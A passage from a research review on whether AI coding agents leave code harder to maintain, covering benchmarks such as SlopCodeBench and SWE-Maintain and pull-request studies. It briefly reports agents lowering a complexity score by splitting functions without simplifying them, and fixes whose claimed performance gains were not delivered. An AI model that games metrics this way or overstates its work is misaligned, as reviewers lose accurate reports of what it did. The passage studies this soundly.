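The agent could have carried forward plain bugs, though, or code that worked but was hard to build on, and only the second is a failure of maintainability. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise some existing benchmarks for being unable to separate the difficulty of a later task from the effects of the agent's earlier changes. SWE-CI has this weakness because it never gives an agent the developers' own code halfway through a task to see whether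 the remaining rounds go better.

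## SlopCodeBench: agents extending their own code

In SWE-CI, an agent inherits a project that people designed, so their good decisions can make its later work easier. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) removes that help by starting agents with an empty folder. They write a small program and then have to extend it as the requirements grow. The name comes from "slop", slang for low-quality code that models produce in bulk.

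### One program, five sets of requirements

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 36 problems by hand and divided each into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the code it wrote for the previous one. It doesn't get its earlier conversation, so it has to figure out how the program works from the code alone.

The specification describes only what the program should do when run. The agent chooses the files, functions and data structures, and it never sees the tests, because prescribed functions or visible tests could reveal part of a good design.

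In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code:

1. The first version finds exact text and simple text patterns in Python files.
2. The second also has to search JavaScript and C++.
3. The third has to search by structure, using patterns in which a placeholder such as $X stands for any piece of code.
4. The fourth adds another kind of search rule and automatic fixes for what the tool finds.
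5. The fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that builds its first version around Python will have a lot to rewrite at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth, while one that keeps each language's details separate from the rest of the tool can add three more languages fairly easily. In one solution, the function that finds matches had reached 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint, with branches for every kind of rule inside a single loop.

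### How erosion and verbosity work

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. The first, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It uses each function's cyclomatic complexity, which starts at 1 and goes up by 1 for each decision point, such as an "if" or a loop. Each function has a complexity mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

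Erosion is the share of a program's total function mass that belongs to functions with complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of complexity 20 and 100 lines, and two functions of complexity 5 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200 and the small ones have a mass of 5 × √25 = 25 each, so erosion is 200/250 = 0.8.

An agent could bring this score down to zero without simplifying anything. The large function has 19 decision points. If the agent splits it into three functions with 7, 6 and 6 decision points, their complexities are 8, 7 and 7, and none is above 10. The split may still help a reader, but the program has as many decision points as before.

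Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated. A line counts if it matches one of 137 patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once, or if it belongs to a block that repeats the structure of another block.

### Most programs got worse

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8 percent of the checkpoints. To pass a checkpoint, code has to pass all of its tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints, so a single uncorrected mistake at the second checkpoint fails every later checkpoint too. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent without the earlier tests, and 66.8 percent when only the tests of explicitly specified behaviour counted.

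Erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. Between the first and last checkpoints, the average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Duplicated code accounted for nearly all the growth in verbosity, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed. The agents seem to have copied existing code when they could have reused it.

For example, Claude Opus 4.7's main function in a problem called forge grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function first read command-line options with a standard Python library. By the end it used a handwritten loop with a pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options. One shared helper function could have replaced those branches.

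Human-written programs also decay, so Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 public Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from each. A "step" in the table is a checkpoint for agents and a sampled commit for people.

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion added per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
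| Verbosity added per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The difference in average levels is large, and the care that famous projects receive doesn't explain it, since projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars had an average erosion of 0.33. The growth rates are harder to compare, because a checkpoint always adds a substantial new requirement, while a commit may change one line and many commits may lie between two sampled ones. Verbosity also rose in most human projects, so agents differ from people more in how much it rises than in how often.

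A high verbosity score can also reflect a deliberate choice. The Transformers library, a popular collection of machine-learning models, scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

### Asking for better code

The standard instructions in these runs were to implement the specification completely, followed by "That is all you need to do." An agent that took this literally had no reason to tidy its code. Orlanski and colleagues therefore gave three of the models two alternative sets of instructions. The "anti-slop" version lists habits to avoid, including oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless checks. The "plan-first" version has the agent plan, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct and then refactor.

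| Model | Instructions | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
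| GPT-5.4 | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

Averaged over whole runs, the anti-slop instructions cut erosion by 34 to 58 percent and verbosity by 28 to 36 percent. Orlanski and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the gain at the start of a run. They report a gain of up to a third on both measures in their summary, but a drop in erosion of up to 62.3 percent in their detailed results. By either figure, these models could write noticeably better code than they did under the standard instructions.

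Despite the better start, quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, about as fast as before. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop instructions ended with better code than it started with. The new instructions also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1 percent on average and usually lowered the share of checkpoints passed. But the plan-first instructions slightly improved results on explicitly specified behaviour, so the losses came mainly from requirements the agent had to infer and from errors carried forward.

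The continuing decline may reflect the wording of the instructions rather than an inability to maintain a growing program. From the second checkpoint on, the anti-slop version told the agent to "focus only on adding in the new features", which is close to telling it to leave old code alone. Plan-first did ask for refactoring, but only in general terms. Both versions also warned against writing "a ton of helper methods", although moving code into helpers is the usual way to break up a long function.

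### Telling the agent which functions to fix

Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, made a much more specific request. They ran 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems with four newer models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, and two open models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. After every turn in which an agent changed code, it received an automatic message listing each changed function with complexity above 6, with a request to bring it under that limit. In a second set of runs, the agents got the same instructions without any measurements, and in a third they got no message.

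Naming the functions almost eliminated erosion, which stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. With the reminder alone, erosion ended at 0.43 for DeepSeek, 0.53 for GLM and 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna, but at only 0.05 for Claude Haiku. The reminder lowered Haiku's erosion by 0.38, so Haiku needed little more than regular prompting, while the other models needed to be told which functions to change.

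This result suggests that a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the decline, at least for this kind of upkeep. The agents could keep complexity down over successive changes if something in their environment repeatedly prompted them to.

However, they achieved it partly by splitting up functions, as in the split-function example. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions back into the code that called them, in both sets of runs, only 8 to 18 percent of the original difference in erosion remained for DeepSeek, GLM and GPT-6 Luna. These models also simplified their code to some extent, since total branching fell by 14 to 21 percent and the code became less verbose.

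The messages had no detectable effect on correctness for any single model. Across all four models, the pass rate on hidden tests was 1.7 percentage points lower for agents that got messages about both complexity and untested code than for agents with the reminder, and one of the statistical analyses indicated a small loss. Messages about untested code alone raised erosion for three of the four models. That fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, since the agents were asked to improve one measured kind of upkeep and did worse on another.

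General requests seem less dependable. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked agents to refactor, and the agents mostly made ordinary edits. On a set of algorithm programs, recognised kinds of restructuring, such as renaming, moving or extracting code, made up only 7 to 21 percent of the outcomes, depending on the model. The agents also added more code than they removed. Repetition may explain some of this, because asking an agent to refactor a program that is already tidy invites needless edits.

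Kadam found that asking for high-quality code could make it less maintainable on short programming tasks. With one attempt per task, an automatic checker found 4 to 7 more maintainability problems per thousand lines for all four models tested. The programs also became 9 to 14 percent longer. The anti-slop instructions may have worked better because they named specific faults.

### Newer models start from a better place

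The original results cover models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and they don't show a steady improvement. Erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49 between GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.5 for OpenAI's main models. It rose slightly for Anthropic's, from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7.

Kadam reran the benchmark on thirteen models current in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 had an erosion of 0.33, Gemini 4 Argon 0.35 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.36, all close to the human average of 0.34. The three weakest open models scored 0.56 or 0.57. Erosion was lower in models that solved more tasks on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark scored by tests. The correlation was −0.97, or about −0.9 without the three weakest models. Kadam's shorter programming tasks showed the same pattern.

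The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the setup affects the scores. Kadam measured erosion of 0.42 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Chapados and colleagues, who used a different harness and measured only the final programs, got 0.43 for the same model with reminders and at least 0.56 without them. Kadam also reports only one erosion figure per model, so the best models' code may still get worse from checkpoint to checkpoint, even if its average erosion is now similar to that of human projects.

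The low pass rates are also out of date. In November, Chapados and colleagues described pass rates on SlopCodeBench as near saturation. However, they measured the share of tests passed at the last checkpoint, which is much more lenient than requiring every test to pass.

### Does erosion make the next change harder?

Erosion matters only if it makes programs harder to change. Orlanski and colleagues checked whether a program's erosion at one checkpoint predicted how well the agent did at the next. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

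| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicted whether the next change would succeed and was only weakly related to its cost. The number of lines of code was a better predictor of both. Changing the complexity cutoff or the weighting of length made little difference to these results. Checkpoints cost 2.2 times as much at the end of a problem as at the start, but the programs had also grown, so poor structure may not be the reason.

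A real effect might not show up in these correlations, since some specifications are much harder than others. The experiment by Chapados and colleagues partly avoids that problem by comparing programs for the same specifications. Reducing erosion to almost nothing did not make the final programs more correct. But much of the reduction came from splitting functions, so the result is better evidence about splitting than about deeper simplification.

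Chapados and colleagues expect good structure to matter more in programs with millions of lines, which are far larger than any in SlopCodeBench, but they have not tested this. They propose a new benchmark with long sequences of change requests to compare how correctly and cheaply agents can change code written with and without the feedback.

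## CodeThread and SWE-Maintain: whether agents leave code harder to maintain

To test fairly whether agents leave code harder to maintain, researchers can give an agent the same later task twice, once on code that people wrote and once on code that an agent wrote. Two groups published such experiments in 2026. CodeThread, published in June, found that agents did worse on agents' code even though it had passed the projects' existing tests. SWE-Maintain, published in October, found about the same drop in performance overall, but no drop when the earlier code had passed its tests.

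### Rebuilding functions from a description

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, turned ordinary benchmark tasks into two-step tasks. They deleted the bodies of the functions each task was about, keeping only the names and inputs. A language model described what each function should do, and an agent wrote the functions again. The same agent then tried to resolve the original issue twice, once starting from its own functions and once from the project's original ones.

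They kept a task only if the agent's functions passed every pass-to-pass test and failed every fail-to-pass test. Both versions therefore passed the old tests but had not yet resolved the issue.

The 1,377 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench Pro and FeatBench, a set of feature requests. They cover 78 projects in ten languages. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when an agent built on agent code instead of human code. It includes only tasks that qualified for all four models.

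| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The rate fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, rose in three and stayed the same in one. Several of these figures are based on very few tasks. FeatBench had only 16 qualifying tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points reflects one task and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points reflects two. GLM's loss of 13.1 points on SWE-bench Pro is much more reliable because it reflects about 34 tasks out of about 260.

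Across the table's 406 tasks, the four models together solved 51 percent on human code and 46 percent on agent code, a gap of 5.5 points. GLM had the largest gap, 9.6 points, while GPT-5 solved the same number on both. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* (2026), an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls the effect consistent across the same four models, which is too strong given GPT-5's result.

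The average loss was 8.2 points on refactoring tasks, 6.3 on new features and 4.1 on bug fixes. A benchmark made up mostly of bug fixes will therefore show the smallest loss. However, only 70 tasks were refactoring, and each had fail-to-pass tests, so they all changed behaviour in some way.

The design probably exaggerates the gap. Agents sometimes fixed the later bug by accident while rebuilding a function. The filter removed those tasks, even though the agent's code was better than the original. Patel and colleagues say that a large majority of tasks survived the filter, but their results for SWE-bench Verified cover only 186 to 233 of 441 tasks, depending on the model. OpenAI found that models have also memorised some SWE-bench fixes, and a memorised fix is more likely to fit the original code than a rewritten version.

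### Changes in behaviour that no test caught

To find out what caused the gap, Patel and colleagues looked at the 454 cases in which an agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. The agent succeeded on the human-written version in 64 percent of these cases and on the agent-written version in 36 percent.

They measured both versions of the earlier code with four standard metrics, two for complexity and two for size. No difference in these metrics helped predict which version would lead to success. But when the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high (95 percent interval 1.15 to 2.92). A language model labelled these changes, and a human check of 50 labels confirmed 48.

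In one C project, the original function returned zero to signal to the rest of the program that a step had failed. The agent's version searched the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the message and carried on. In a TypeScript project, an agent gave a menu option a "disabled" property that the original didn't have, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. The agent then copied the mistake into a new option, and all nine tests for the follow-on task failed.

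*SWE-Milestone* describes a similar case from nushell, a command-line shell that should report an error when the command "break" appears outside a loop. The human fix exempted one known false alarm, while the agent's fix turned the error off in every block of code. The agent's version passed the tests only because another function had its own fallback.

Such changes explain only part of the gap. In 262 cases, only the human version led to success and the agent's version differed from it in more than style. A language model traced the later failure to that difference in 54 of these cases (21 percent). Most of the other failures had a different cause, which Patel and colleagues did not identify. An agent also cannot reproduce behaviour that its description leaves out, so some of these differences may be due more to the description than to the agent.

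### Three tasks in a row

Pan and colleagues built SWE-Maintain from successive changes that developers made to 50 Python projects. Each of its 100 episodes has three tasks in their original order. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. It begins every task with a fresh conversation, so only the code carries over.

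Pan and colleagues first replayed the developers' patches and checked that the tests from earlier tasks kept passing, except where the developers had later changed the behaviour on purpose. So if an earlier test fails after an agent does the work, the agent's code must have caused the failure.

The experiments covered five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, for a total of 1,996 pairs of runs. The table shows how much better or worse agents did on their own code than on the developers' code, in percentage points with 95 percent intervals. The last column uses a stricter standard, under which an agent must solve the new task and leave all earlier tests passing.

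| Code the agent had left behind | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Failed some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passed them, and had not already solved the next task | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

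All ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code. The average loss on the new task was 4.0 points when it was the second task and 7.2 points when it was the third. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because on the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points and in the opposite direction. When agents succeeded in both runs, they used only about 3 percent more tokens on their own code.

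### Failures that nobody asked the agent to repair

When agents continued from their own earlier code, two-thirds of the projects they started with already failed earlier tests. Only 1.9 percent of the tasks that started from such a project ended with every test passing.

An inherited failure can also cause an agent to fail the next task. In the project python_unidiff, which reads files listing changes to code, Claude Code had to add a function that accepts such a list as a string. Its function lost the line endings when it split the string into lines, so the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the program accept strings. The agent did this correctly when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused its earlier line-splitting method and failed.

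If Pan and colleagues are right, the technical debt that agents leave consists less of untidy code than of earlier behaviour that is broken or missing and that nobody asks the next agent to repair. One-task benchmarks and training miss this debt, because a failed task counts against the agent only once and the next task starts from sound code.

The two-thirds figure does not measure how often agents damage working software. On average, agents solved only about 43 percent of the first tasks, so most of the inherited failures at the second task were jobs the agent had not finished. In 28 percent of all inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change. Maintainers would normally refuse such patches. The tests were also hidden, so agents could not see what was failing, and the 1.9 percent figure does not show that agents ignore failures they know about.

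Even code that passed the earlier tests could fail later ones. In parse_crontab, a program that reads schedules, the first task was to make the code work under Python 3, which had dropped the name "xrange". The developer defined the missing name once for the whole file. The agent replaced it only in the function that the task exercised, and both versions passed the tests for two tasks. Later code from the project's history used the shared definition, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version. This is close to the example of the tax rate in five files, although a programmer writing that later code on top of the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing name.

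Pan and colleagues conclude that protecting later maintenance requires keeping earlier tests passing rather than reviewing agents' code for style or structure. Keeping the tests passing is good advice, but ruling out such review goes too far, because tests cannot protect behaviour they do not check, and a reviewer might have noticed the narrow fix in parse_crontab.

### Why the two experiments differ

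CodeThread's filter admitted only code that passed the existing tests, and agents still did worse on it. SWE-Maintain found no measurable loss on such code. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work | Rebuilding functions from a description | One or two real changes |
| Later tasks | 406 shared by all four models | 200 |
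| Projects | 78, in ten languages | 50, all in Python, with a median of 1,744 lines |
| Files in the developers' later change | 3.3 on average | 1 (median) |
| Models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Gap on the new task when earlier code passed its tests | −5.5 points | −1.1 points |

The size of the later task seems to matter. Across all tasks each model attempted, the CodeThread gap was 3.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, where developers changed 1.2 files on average, and 6.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, where they changed 5.2. SWE-Maintain's tasks are closer to those in SWE-bench Verified, and its interval for solving the new task, −3.8 to +1.6, includes a loss of 3.1 points, so the two experiments are compatible for small changes. Pan and colleagues' claim that their data exclude a loss of more than half a point holds only for the stricter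 standard in the last column of their results.

CodeThread also had agents work again on functions they had just rebuilt, while 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain did not depend on earlier ones. Those independent tasks would dilute any effect of bad code in SWE-Maintain. But overlap between tasks isn't harmful in itself, because agents in SWE-Maintain did better on their own code when their earlier change had already touched functions that the next task needed.

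The studies also tested different models. GPT-5 showed no overall loss in CodeThread, so two newer models might show none on the same tasks. Patel and colleagues give no intervals for their gaps and ran each task only once per condition, so some of the variation between their models is probably due to chance. The best current reading is that agent code that passes its tests reduces later agents' performance only slightly on small fixes in small projects, and possibly by several points on larger changes.

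A third experiment, *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger loss. Seven models worked through chains of three to five bugs whose fixes touched overlapping code. They resolved 58.9 percent of the bugs when the code contained the developers' fixes for earlier bugs, and 36.5 percent when it contained the models' own. Letting an agent keep its earlier conversation raised the second figure only to 36.9 percent. Failed repairs stayed in the code here too, so the drop is not a measure of how untidy the code became.

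Some of the ChainSWE failures nevertheless came from skipped upkeep. In the MONAI project, the developers' fix for one issue changed five files, but an agent edited only the two that the issue named and left out three supporting refactorings. A later repair then failed, even though the agent had edited the right file correctly. In the amaranth project, an agent made the opposite mistake. It rewrote three unrelated files while fixing a bug, and all eight tests for a later bug in two of those files failed. Rewarding agents for changing more code would make such unrelated rewrites more common.

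None of these experiments covers all of upkeep. SWE-Maintain excludes changes that only update documentation or dependencies, and refactoring that leaves behaviour unchanged. An agent that neglected all three would lose marks only if the neglect caused a later task to fail.

### Do code metrics predict later trouble?

Neither CodeThread's metrics nor SWE-Maintain's predicted which earlier changes would make an agent fail later. Pan and colleagues tested six properties, including the size of the earlier change and the complexity of the changed code, and found no link between any of them and failures on the agent's own code. Simpler code was associated with more cases in which the agent succeeded only on its own code, but this finding is based on 53 successes. The lack of a link to failures fits what Chapados and colleagues found: complexity feedback significantly reduced erosion, the concentration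 of complexity in a few functions, without affecting correctness.

Agents do seem to need more effort to work with untidy code. For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made pairs of projects that behaved alike but differed in tidiness. They had agents either mess up a clean project, for instance by duplicating logic and adding dead code, or clean up a messy one. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times each on both versions. It passed equally often on both, but on the cleaner code it used 7 to 8 percent fewer tokens and returned 34 percent less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure tidiness, but the unchanged pass rate does not favour their employer.

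Less capable models may be more sensitive to bad code. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to refactor 5,000 short Python programs and checked whether the programs still passed their tests. They compared programs with high and low scores on CodeHealth, a measure of how hard code is for people to understand. Five medium-sized models broke the healthier programs 9 to 15 percentage points less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13 percent of the healthier programs and 16 percent of the less healthy ones, but its sample was smaller, at 1,000, and the difference could be due to chance. With Claude Code, the rates were 4 and 5 percent.

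Even for the medium-sized models, CodeHealth was a poor guide to individual programs. Prediction rules that combined it with program length and the model's own uncertainty scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) links the same measure to the number of tokens agents used to review 465 pull requests. Its main analysis did not adjust for the size of the files the agents read, so file size may explain some of that link.

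When a capable agent makes the next change, a better score on a code metric is weak evidence that the change will succeed, though it may well mean the change takes less work. A developer who rewarded agents for good metrics would mainly be rewarding them for reducing later work.

### When people do the later work

Agents do all the later work in CodeThread and SWE-Maintain, but people still do most of it in real projects. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that human developers had made 87.7 percent of 2,070 commits that modified agents' code. A person may struggle with code that an agent handles easily, or the reverse.

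The closest human experiment is from late 2024, before autonomous coding agents were common. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) had developers add a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. It then randomly assigned 75 other people to extend the resulting code without AI. They took a median of 136 minutes on the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on the rest. The difference could easily be chance, since the interval for the AI-assisted code ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Code quality after the second round did not differ significantly either.

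This is evidence against AI assistance making code much harder to maintain, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People extending AI-assisted code more often made an already complicated function worse, in 22 of 40 cases compared with 11 of 35 for unassisted code. They also removed such problems more often, in 8 cases compared with 3. The first group of developers mostly steered their assistants closely, so the experiment provides little evidence about code that an agent writes alone.

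People may also find agents' code hard to change because they never learned how it works. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) had 54 computing students build a small web game. One group used an agent that edited the code directly, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short generic examples. The agent users built more accurate games but understood their own code much less well. Both groups then had to extend their games without the agent. The agent users did only slightly better overall, and they did worse than chatbot users whose first versions had been equally accurate.

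Developers sometimes notice that they understand generated code less well than their own. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), participants rated how well they understood code they had written and code a model had generated for them. They rated their own code higher in 12 cases, the generated code higher in 3, and both the same in 18. Comparing the two runs in SWE-Maintain cannot show what a person loses by not writing the code, because the agent starts every task with no memory of the last one, regardless of who wrote the code.

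## What agents do in real projects

Researchers choose the tasks in an experiment, so the results cannot show what kinds of work agents do when developers use them. Public projects offer some evidence, because coding agents often leave a signature on the pull requests they write. The earliest comparison of these pull requests with human ones counts against the idea that agents neglect upkeep.

### More tests and refactoring than people

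Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, searched GitHub for pull requests marked "Generated with Claude Code" from the tool's first two months, February 24 to April 30, 2025. They matched 567 of these with 567 human pull requests by the same developers for the same projects. They read a sample of the merged requests, 213 by the agent and 221 by people, and labelled each with one or more purposes.

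| Purpose | Agent's requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| New features | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Refactoring | 24.9% | 14.9% |
| Documentation | 22.1% | 14.0% |
| Tests | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| Build settings and dependencies | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Code style | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Automatic testing and release set-up | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| Speed and memory use | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Housekeeping, such as version updates | 3.8% | 10.4% |

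The agent's requests included features about as often as people's did, but more often included refactoring, documentation and tests. People did more housekeeping, but that difference depends on how housekeeping is defined. If it includes build settings and release set-up, the figures are 20.7 percent for the agent and 21.2 percent for people.

The agent's requests were also more likely to have several purposes (about 40 percent did, compared with 12 percent of people's), so its percentages tend to be higher for every kind of work. If each label counts as one piece of work, refactoring makes up 16 percent of the agent's work and 13 percent of people's, and documentation makes up 14 and 12 percent. The difference is still large for tests, at 12 and 4 percent. Features make up 17 percent of the agent's work and 24 percent of people's.

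Most of the agent's extra upkeep was therefore testing, often in the same request as other work. Features with tests were the most common combination, at 9.0 percent of its requests. In one project, a request from the agent raised the share of code covered by tests from 70 to 94 percent.

These figures contradict a simple version of the behaviour claim, that agents do little upkeep. They don't show what agents do by default, because developers chose the tasks and gave instructions that aren't public. A developer who dislikes writing tests may leave them to the agent and write the features personally. Because the same developers submitted both the agent and the human pull requests, this would raise the agent's share of tests and lower the human share. Watanabe and colleagues partly avoided this problem by taking some human pull requests from before Claude Code came out.

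A larger count is less favorable to agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents up to August 2025. Of these, 43 percent were for features, 24 percent for bug fixes, 12 percent for documentation, and 7 percent each for tests and refactoring. Among Claude Code's pull requests, 54 percent were for features and less than 6 percent for refactoring.

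This count gives each request only one label, so a feature that comes with tests is counted as a feature and the tests aren't counted. It also has no human requests for comparison. The two studies cover different projects, and we can't tell from either what share of their work agents would devote to upkeep if they chose it themselves.

### Which changes maintainers accept

If maintainers prefer new work, they should accept features from agents more readily than upkeep. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 7,156 pull requests from the same collection that Rahman and colleagues used. The study included only closed requests that someone other than the creator had commented on or reviewed.

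| Kind of change | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Chores (routine maintenance) | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| Refactoring | 71.2% |
| Features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Performance | 55.4% |

Maintainers accepted chores and documentation much more often than features, but they accepted tests and performance work less often, so the ranking doesn't separate upkeep from new work. A reviewer can check a corrected sentence in a manual faster than a new payment system, and Pinna and colleagues note that maintainers may also review documentation less strictly. A high acceptance rate may therefore reflect how small or harmless the changes were more than how badly the project needed them.

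Many maintainers also leave no record of their thinking. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 90.6 percent of the requests in their larger set. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read 654 rejected requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people, and found no explanation for 67.9 percent. Reviewers gave excessive size as the reason for rejecting eight agent requests and no human ones. But at the agents' rate, we would expect fewer than two among the human requests, so finding none is weak evidence of a difference.

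An agent's upkeep work may not do what the agent promised, even when a maintainer merges it. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 attempts by agents to fix performance problems in public projects. They chose 30 merged fixes that had changed a test and ran the code before and after each fix. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three improved performance less than the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that no test covered.

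Maintainers accepted fixes with tests no more often than fixes without them. They merged about 70 percent of an agent's fixes in projects where it had a good record, compared with 31 to 37 percent where it did not. Relying on an agent's record is sensible for a busy reviewer, but it means that merges partly reflect trust in the agent rather than the quality of the change.

Deletions made up 26 percent of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15 percent in refused ones, and the difference remained when Qi and colleagues compared fixes by the same agent or in the same project. Maintainers did not penalise agents for removing code in this kind of upkeep, contrary to the suspicion that people always prefer additions. They may like deletion itself, or a fix that removes slow code may be easier to understand than one that adds a workaround.

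### New infrastructure and old

The most detailed comparison of agents with people concerns infrastructure code, the files that define a system's servers, networks and access rights. Programs such as Terraform read these files and set up the resources. Mistakes can last a long time, for instance when nobody removes a server the system no longer needs.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, October 2026) covers 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026. It distinguishes "disclosed" agents, which open pull requests under their own name or sign the description, from "silent" agents, which leave traces only in individual commits, usually in a pull request under a developer's name. It treats older automation bots as a separate group, including Dependabot, which uses fixed rules to propose updates to outside packages.

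Two language models labelled the changes, and Barrak and colleagues corrected the estimated shares using a human check of 480 labels. The table shows the main kinds of change as a percentage of each group's requests.

| Kind of change | People | Silent agents | Disclosed agents | Older bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create new modules or environments | 21.4 | 19.9 | 34.0 | 0.5 |
| Extend existing modules | 20.2 | 18.8 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
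| Change existing settings | 19.3 | 14.7 | 11.2 | 2.0 |
| Fix | 8.6 | 15.4 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Upgrade versions | 7.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 88.2 |
| Refactor | 3.7 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| Remove | 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

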